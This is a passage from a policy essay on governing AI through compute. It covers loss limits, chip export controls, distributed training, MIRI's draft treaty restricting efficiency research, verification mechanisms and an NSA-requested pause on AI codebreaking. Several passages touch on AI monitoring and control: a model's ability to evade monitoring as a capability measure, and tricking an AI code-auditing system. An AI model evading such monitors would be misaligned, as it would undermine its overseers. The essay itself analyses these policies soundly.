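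OpenAI's history supports this objection. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have done little to slow the company while its models learned to reason through hard problems and work as agents.

Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure by making the reported loss worse without making the model weaker, which would let them avoid the limit easily. This objection assumes that developers act in bad faith. Outside evaluators with access to the training process might catch some of them, but a published loss figure alone would not be enough.

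Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to give models goals that people did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could spend the time before a limit is lifted finding better ways to train. A loss limit might therefore increase efficiency research, and developers would have stronger methods ready when the limit moved.

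Kaplan would instead keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan sees these as compatible with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period after each new model finishes training. The combined measures would have distinguished GPT-4.5 from o3, but they would be harder to turn into a binding rule, because companies would have to agree on several tests and on what to do when the results conflicted. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in the choice, since a limit on loss per token could restrict Anthropic first. Even so, the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is strong evidence against using loss alone.

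### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls are meant to leave China with less compute than the United States, so unlike a compute threshold, they don't depend on a fixed estimate of how much compute is dangerous. If a better algorithm doubles what every chip can do, the ratio between what the two countries' chips can do stays the same.

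The controls can preserve a lead, but they can't keep any given capability out of China for good. If a country has k times less compute for training than its rival, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the country reaches the same capability later by

ln k / ln r years

If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, halving a developer's compute delays it by 3.6 months, and a tenfold cut delays it by a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the delays are 7.6 months and 2.1 years. The same restriction therefore causes a shorter delay when efficiency improves faster.

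Controls on where Nvidia's chips could be sent had not stopped Chinese developers from using them, because the developers rented time in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). Congress was considering stricter controls in early December.

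Critics of export controls argue that scarcity makes rivals more inventive, and they usually cite DeepSeek. It trained V3 on the H800, a chip whose connections to other chips Nvidia had slowed to comply with American rules. DeepSeek's engineers found and published ways to reduce the effect of the slower connections. If scarcity leads to more work of this kind, the controls could speed up efficiency research everywhere, including in the countries they are meant to slow.

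It is doubtful that this makes up for the missing chips. Suppose that a shortage halves a developer's compute but raises its yearly efficiency gain from tenfold to twelvefold. It would take

ln 2 / ln (12 / 10) ≈ 3.8 years

to get back to where it would have been. Even that is generous, because finding better methods also takes chips. MiniMax and Z.ai spend most of their research compute on experiments, so a shortage reduces the number of ideas they can test. The companies with the most chips have also made many of the largest efficiency gains, including the transformer. And Moonshot's reported expectation of slower releases doesn't fit the idea that losing chips would help it.

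The better version of the critics' argument is that a shortage of chips gives developers more reason to work on efficiency. When they publish their results, poorer developers in every country benefit. Export controls can therefore slow China's leading companies and still help spread capabilities more widely. People who judge the controls only by the gap between American and Chinese models can easily overlook this drawback.

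### Training across many sites

Large training runs are easier to monitor when they need a single large, power-hungry building, but they increasingly don't. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company combines several of its own data centres, mainly because it can't get enough electricity at a single site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many volunteers or small firms contribute chips over the internet, and nobody is fully in charge.

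Either one weakens monitoring that looks for individual sites, since each site may seem too small to matter. Decentralised training may also leave no company to regulate and no single place to stop a run. So far it has produced only fairly small models, with around 10 billion parameters, which do worse on benchmarks than ordinary models of the same size. By mid-2025 the best-known start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total, a tiny sum by the standards of frontier training.

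Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in spreading out a training run. Hospitals or firms could help to train a model without handing over their private data, and shared models could reduce the power of a few large companies. The researchers think chips would remain no less important, because spreading out a run changes where the computation can happen but doesn't reduce the amount needed. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead and export controls to remain relevant.

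Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings, because hidden data centres are hard to find, whereas only a few factories make advanced chips. Inspectors could start by visiting known data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Later, chips could report their own location, but engineers would first have to make them much harder to tamper with. Most of the other tools they examine need years of development. Scher and Thiergart still think verification is feasible if governments want it enough, because inspectors with physical access can often make up for immature technology.

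### When compute-based governance would stop working

Tracking chips works only while training a dangerous model requires more chips than anyone could plausibly own unnoticed. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what would leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. The paper bases its analysis on a proposed treaty that would ban training above a compute threshold and monitor all chips except those in small groups.

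Better algorithms undermine such an arrangement because governments have to keep lowering the number of chips that triggers monitoring, and eventually a group of chips too small to be monitored can train a dangerous model. Barnett argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett defines this as a model that could cause disaster directly, greatly speed up the development of another model that would, or be modified to do either.

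Barnett gives no date, but a rough calculation shows how much the date depends on the rate of progress. Suppose that training such a model would take 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, that a data-centre chip sustains 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second and a consumer card 10^14, and that someone is willing to run either for a year. The table gives the time until each could train the model.

| Yearly fall in compute | 100 data-centre chips | One consumer card |
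|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 9.4 years |
| Sixfold | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |
| Tenfold | 2.0 years | 4.5 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |

The starting figure is arbitrary, because nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model would take. The times for a single card are probably too short, because one card has far too little memory for a large model, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest savings appear only at large scale. The times for 100 chips are more worrying, because an arrangement that exempts small clusters would fail long before anyone could train a dangerous model at home.

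Other events could end governments' control sooner. Chips could spread too widely to count, states could refuse inspections, or someone could train a dangerous model before any agreement existed. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few, and the weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte of storage. A government that deletes its copy can't prove to a rival that no other copy exists. Barnett classes both efficiency gains and the creation of such a model as almost impossible to reverse, whereas weak enforcement or a refusal to allow inspections could still change.

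Barnett wants governments to act early because there is no clear sign of when the last chance to do so has passed. The recommended steps are to find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, and make companies disclose what their models can do. Barnett describes these steps as fairly cheap. That is plausible for a register of chips, but less so for another recommendation, to limit direct sales to small buyers and have them rent computing through the cloud instead. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 85% of academics had no budget for renting chips. Limiting direct sales would take away the machines that most of them rely on.

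All of these measures concern hardware, and none slows the progress that makes hardware less of an obstacle. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some of the research.

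## Proposals to withhold or restrict efficiency research

Chip controls become less effective as training methods improve, so some researchers want to slow the spread of new methods or stop people from looking for them. The mildest proposal would let whoever finds a cheaper way to train a model decide whether to share it, and the most severe would make the research illegal. The leading American companies already keep most of their methods secret, although no law requires them to.

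| Option | Who decides | Who can still use the method |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher keeps a result private | The researcher | The researcher, and anyone who finds it independently |
| Review before publication | An employer, journal, funder or public body | The research group, and everyone else if the reviewers approve |
| Company secrecy | The company | The company, until staff leave or rivals catch up |
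| Government protection | A security or export agency | The companies and staff that the agency approves |
| Legal ban | Governments, probably by treaty | Nobody who obeys the law |

### Holding back a paper

Scientists have sometimes agreed to restrict their own research. The Asilomar conference of 1975 produced voluntary guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out a few especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic microbes. This approach is harder to apply to efficiency research, because a better optimizer has no particular dangerous use to rule out.

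Keeping quiet also achieves little if other people are close to the same idea. Suppose that m other groups are working on it independently, that each has a steady chance of success, and that each would need T years on average. The first of them will then succeed after an average of

T / m years

If five other groups would each take two years on average to find a method independently, a researcher who keeps it secret delays its publication by about five months on average. The delay is longer if the next group to find it also keeps it secret.

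A journal, funder or employer that reviewed papers before publication could hold back far more of them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes a version in which high-risk organisations submit their research plans and results to inspectors, perhaps with software doing much of the reading. Scher concedes that the later effects of research are hard to predict. For example, a reviewer in 2024 would have had little reason to stop Muon, an optimiser that was used in the NanoGPT speedrun and later to train large models.

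### From open papers to company secrecy

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 in enough detail for others to rebuild it. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In 2019 it delayed the full release of GPT-2 for nearly nine months because of possible misuse. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 was far less detailed, and OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some generative AI papers for six months to protect its competitive position.

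A company may keep an efficient training method secret for commercial or safety reasons, and how it uses the method is better evidence of its motive than the secrecy itself. A company that wants profit will use the method as fast as it can and sell the resulting model, while one that fears the capability itself would also limit its own use. Most of the secrecy looks commercial by this test, since the companies that hide their methods keep training stronger models with them. The test isn't perfect, because a company that considers its rivals careless could hide a method from them for safety reasons and still use it.

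Commercial and safety motives for withholding information are hard to separate in METR's recent assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it worried that the material could speed up other developers. Faster rivals would take customers from it and also intensify a race that it considers dangerous. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

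Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions also removed an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of METR's access but wants Congress to demand the full report. The public lost much of the evidence on a question that matters for safety, whatever Anthropic's motive was.

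### Government protection of training methods

A government could also require companies to guard their methods. The United States already has the legal tools for this, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the "deemed export" rule, an American organisation needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign citizen, even one who works in the same office. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid patent applicants from publishing or even using their inventions. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography over the decades.

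Training methods are harder to guard than weights or data because, as Scher notes, an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge. An employee who leaves a company can't memorise a trillion weights, but can easily remember Muon's formula and its three coefficients. If the companies did keep their methods from leaking, Scher expects outsiders would have to rely on what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier.

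Government protection would weaken what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, but not the performance effect. Followers would take longer to reach a given capability, while the leaders kept using the protected methods to build stronger models. That might satisfy people who mainly fear terrorists. The researchers at MIRI fear what the leaders could build, so they want a ban that applies to everyone.

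### MIRI's draft agreement

The agreement, which MIRI published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build ASI safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist yet and propose reaching it in stages.

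The first part of the agreement limits training and chips:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

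The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on chips would affect few hobbyists. Running at full capacity, sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years.

Better training methods would soon make these limits too generous. Even if training efficiency only tripled each year, the exemption would have to shrink from 16 chips to about two within two years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring them morally wrong.

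They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of normal progress at once. Later estimates from Gundlach and colleagues are far higher at large scale. A new approach to AI outside deep learning might need very little compute from the start. Limits on chips would give no warning of either kind of jump.

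Article VIII therefore restricts research into improvements to general-purpose training that would greatly raise a model's abilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". It also restricts research into methods for training across many small sites, advances in making AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

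An international body would divide the restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if they let the body monitor and review it. Prohibited research would have to stop, and countries could not fund, teach, host or publish it. Each country would set penalties and create an agency to explain the rules to researchers and take reports from people who had discovered a prohibited method by accident.

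The word "dramatically" is vague. Seven methods that each cut compute by 30% would together cut it about twelvefold if their effects multiplied, although none of them is dramatic alone. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues go further than its text and call for a prohibition on all research that might make AI more efficient to train, which would include work on even a modestly better optimizer.

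The exemption for applications is just as hard to apply. The transformer's first big success was in translating English into German, a specific application, so a regulator in 2017 might well have approved the work. Under the draft, the international body could change its definitions as the field changed, but it usually wouldn't learn that a method mattered until people had started using it.

Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for secrecy by default. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone, unless the government decides to release it. An agency decides day to day what the doctrine covers, and the draft would set up a similar office for AI.

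Knowledge of how to train AI models has already spread through companies and universities around the world, which weakens the comparison. Scher and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They also call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defend it only as a condition for preventing artificial superintelligence.

### How much compute it takes to find a better method

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so limits on chips might slow efficiency research without a separate ban. To test this possibility, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the combined speed of the hardware. Some papers gave too little detail for one or both estimates.

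| Innovation | Purpose | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Network design | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| AdamW | Optimizer | 1.8 × 10^19 | Not available |
| FlashAttention | Faster calculation of attention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreading a large model over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

Eight H100s run at about 8,000 trillion operations a second by the same measure, roughly 90 times as fast as the machine used for the transformer paper. Training all the models for that paper took about as many operations in total as Karpathy's $73 nanochat run.

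Barnett then simulated two kinds of limit. A cap on total operations would give each researcher a budget, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, which cloud companies or counters on the chips could enforce. A cap on hardware would limit how many chips each researcher could own or use. Even an operations cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or a hardware cap of eight H100s, would have blocked only about half of the innovations.

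The cap on computation and the cap on hardware block different work. ZeRO took almost no computation but needed many chips at once, so only a hardware cap would have stopped it. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, often because they perform the same mathematics faster, and researchers can check that the answer is the same without training a whole model.

Barnett counts all 36 innovations equally, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to the transformer, which falls far below both caps. A cap that blocked half of the innovations could therefore have blocked much less than half of the progress. Researchers would also have adapted, for example by running their chips for longer or stopping bad experiments sooner, but even doubling their effective budget makes little difference on a logarithmic scale.

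Gaps in the data also make caps look less effective than they are. The papers report successful experiments and leave out most of the failures. They seldom include the later large-scale tests that convince a company to use a method, even though the biggest savings appear only at large scale. With tight caps, someone could still have invented the transformer but might not have learned how good it was. The data also exclude closed models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish enough about them.

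Caps on compute might also slow research more in the future. The number of operations used in a typical innovation's experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the total speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If both trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. But these figures measure the compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Chip performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were choosing to spend more.

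MIRI's agreement allows unmonitored groups of up to 16 chips, twice Barnett's cap of eight. At least half of the innovations would have been possible under MIRI's limit. Barnett, who also helped draft the agreement, concludes that compute caps would need support from other measures, such as laws.

### Whether inspectors could verify a ban

A country that stopped its own research would want proof that its rivals had stopped too. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and large industrial plants, but AI research leaves few physical traces apart from chips, and Barnett found that much of it needs very few of those. Scher examined how governments might check anyway and selected 28 mechanisms:

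| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, monitoring of work computers |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, scanning what AI models are working on |
| Spread of AI methods and models | 3 | Guarding algorithms and data, keeping models that can do AI research from spreading |

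Five of the 28 aren't verification in the usual sense. One is for national leaders to declare that a secret project would be a serious offence.

Many of the other proposals have precedents. The American nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. A programme that rewards people for reporting financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and Scher suggests similar payments, with asylum for informants and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. It gives its members the right to demand an inspection at short notice, but no country has ever used that right.

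Scher rates whistleblowers and intelligence work as the best ways to find secret projects, and automated checks as the best way to watch known companies. An AI system could read a company's code and report only that it contained a new training method, which would protect the company's other secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

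Another promising check is for inspectors to review all training on large, declared clusters, where they could spot any method that nobody had published before the ban. A secret team might find a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. The check doesn't help if the new method is so efficient that the hidden chips are enough.

Enforcing restrictions would mean monitoring a fairly small number of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Most would probably obey a law restricting the research, and investors would withdraw. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

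Even imperfect enforcement could then make a large difference. Suppose that effort fell to 10% and that the logarithm of the yearly gain fell in proportion. A tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed would become

10^0.1 ≈ 1.26-fold

and a hundredfold fall would take 20 years instead of two. This is probably too optimistic, because the researchers who remained would pick the best ideas first. It also assumes that people do the research.

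Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore considers hidden data centres the hardest problem and thinks it gets worse as AI improves. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research. A ban that depends on watching a few thousand people would have to start before AI systems could replace them.

Scher remains uncertain how well verification would work. On this evidence, inspectors could probably confirm that large companies had stopped, but could not rule out that a small group was continuing. Scher and Barnett both work at MIRI and helped to write the agreement, which makes the serious difficulties their papers report with it more credible.

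### The case against restriction

Independent discovery is a problem for every option except a worldwide ban, as the quick arrival of rivals to OpenAI's o1 suggests. If one country restricts publication, researchers elsewhere can find and publish the same methods, and the first country loses the credit and perhaps some of its scientists. MIRI's proposal addresses this by including every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

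Restrictions also make mistakes harder to find. Academics could correct the accepted explanation of CLIP's success because they knew how OpenAI had trained it. Outsiders who don't know a company's methods can't check what it reports about their cost, energy use or risks. Giving outside evaluators confidential access can replace some of this scrutiny, but the redactions in METR's report show the limits of that approach.

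The ban would also limit energy savings. Scher and colleagues' notes extend the restrictions to better methods for running models, and Article VIII covers more efficient chips. Most AI electricity goes to running models, so a ban would stop the energy used per answer from falling while people went on asking questions. Supporters can reply that the agreement would also end large training runs, and that past efficiency gains haven't reduced total electricity use. They are probably right about the total, at least for now, but each task that people still gave to AI would use more electricity than it needed to.

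Restrictions short of a ban tend to favour whoever already has the methods. If reviewers or security agencies withheld university papers, large companies would keep their private methods and face fewer capable rivals, while researchers in poorer countries would lose the most.

A full ban would prevent the companies from using new methods, but it would give great power to governments. The United States and China would lead MIRI's coalition, interview researchers, place auditors in organisations and receive everything the inspectors learned. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because they expect the alternative to be worse. They argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument persuades only readers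 who think superintelligence is a realistic near-term prospect. Anyone who doubts it would be accepting the certain harm of surveillance for a speculative benefit.

Opponents can also point to adaptation, such as better defences, as a less intrusive alternative. Scher and colleagues support better defences but doubt they would be enough, because some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against.

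American law is another obstacle, because courts presume that an order to stop somebody from publishing is unconstitutional. In 1979 the government obtained such an order against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the "born secret" doctrine, which treats information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it is created, violates the right to free speech. The government would find it harder to justify an order against a paper on cheaper training, which is much less directly connected to a weapon than the design of a hydrogen bomb.

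Encryption is a closer parallel. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a military item and controlled its export. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges found that the later export rules on encryption code violated the right to free speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. A treaty wouldn't remove the free speech problem, because American courts apply the constitution to treaties as well.

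A government has more freedom to restrict what researchers do than what they write. It can attach conditions to its own grants and regulate the use of chips much as it regulates dangerous laboratories. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries begin by limiting the funding and publication of research. In the United States, limits on funding would be much easier to defend in court than limits on publication, but they would miss most frontier research because companies pay for it themselves.

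### The NSA's pause on codebreaking

In late 2026 the American government arranged a pause in a neighbouring field, the mathematics of encryption. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on these problems. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios on 6 December in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

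VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had agreed. A Reuters report published a day later in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed sources who said that all three had. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work in the field and to require that it see any important finding first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

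The episode gives some support to both sides of the debate about efficiency research. It shows that a few large companies will stop a line of research when a government asks, and that they can keep this private for months. But OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed on 5 December that their researchers had each independently found weaknesses in widely used encryption, so a third team could presumably do the same. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

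Codebreaking research is much easier to restrict than research on cheaper training. A method for breaking a particular code is a specific hazard that an expert can recognise, like the bird-flu mutations in biology. Only a few companies seem to have models strong enough for codebreaking, whereas thousands of people can test a training method on eight chips. The companies also lose little income when they stop looking for weaknesses in encryption, but they would fall behind any rival that carried on looking for cheaper ways to train if they stopped.

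OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government's role but called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it. That interest is also a reason for caution, because the NSA breaks other countries' codes, and seeing new weaknesses first would help it spy as well as warn the public.

The pause on codebreaking also has a clear purpose and a possible end. The weaknesses that the two companies found do not affect new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Once banks, browsers and governments have switched to those standards, the secret will matter much less. Google and Mozilla have already sped up their plans to switch. No software update would make cheaper training safe in the same way. A pause on efficiency research would have to last until society had defences against each dangerous capability or, in MIRI's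 view, until researchers knew how to build a superintelligence safely.
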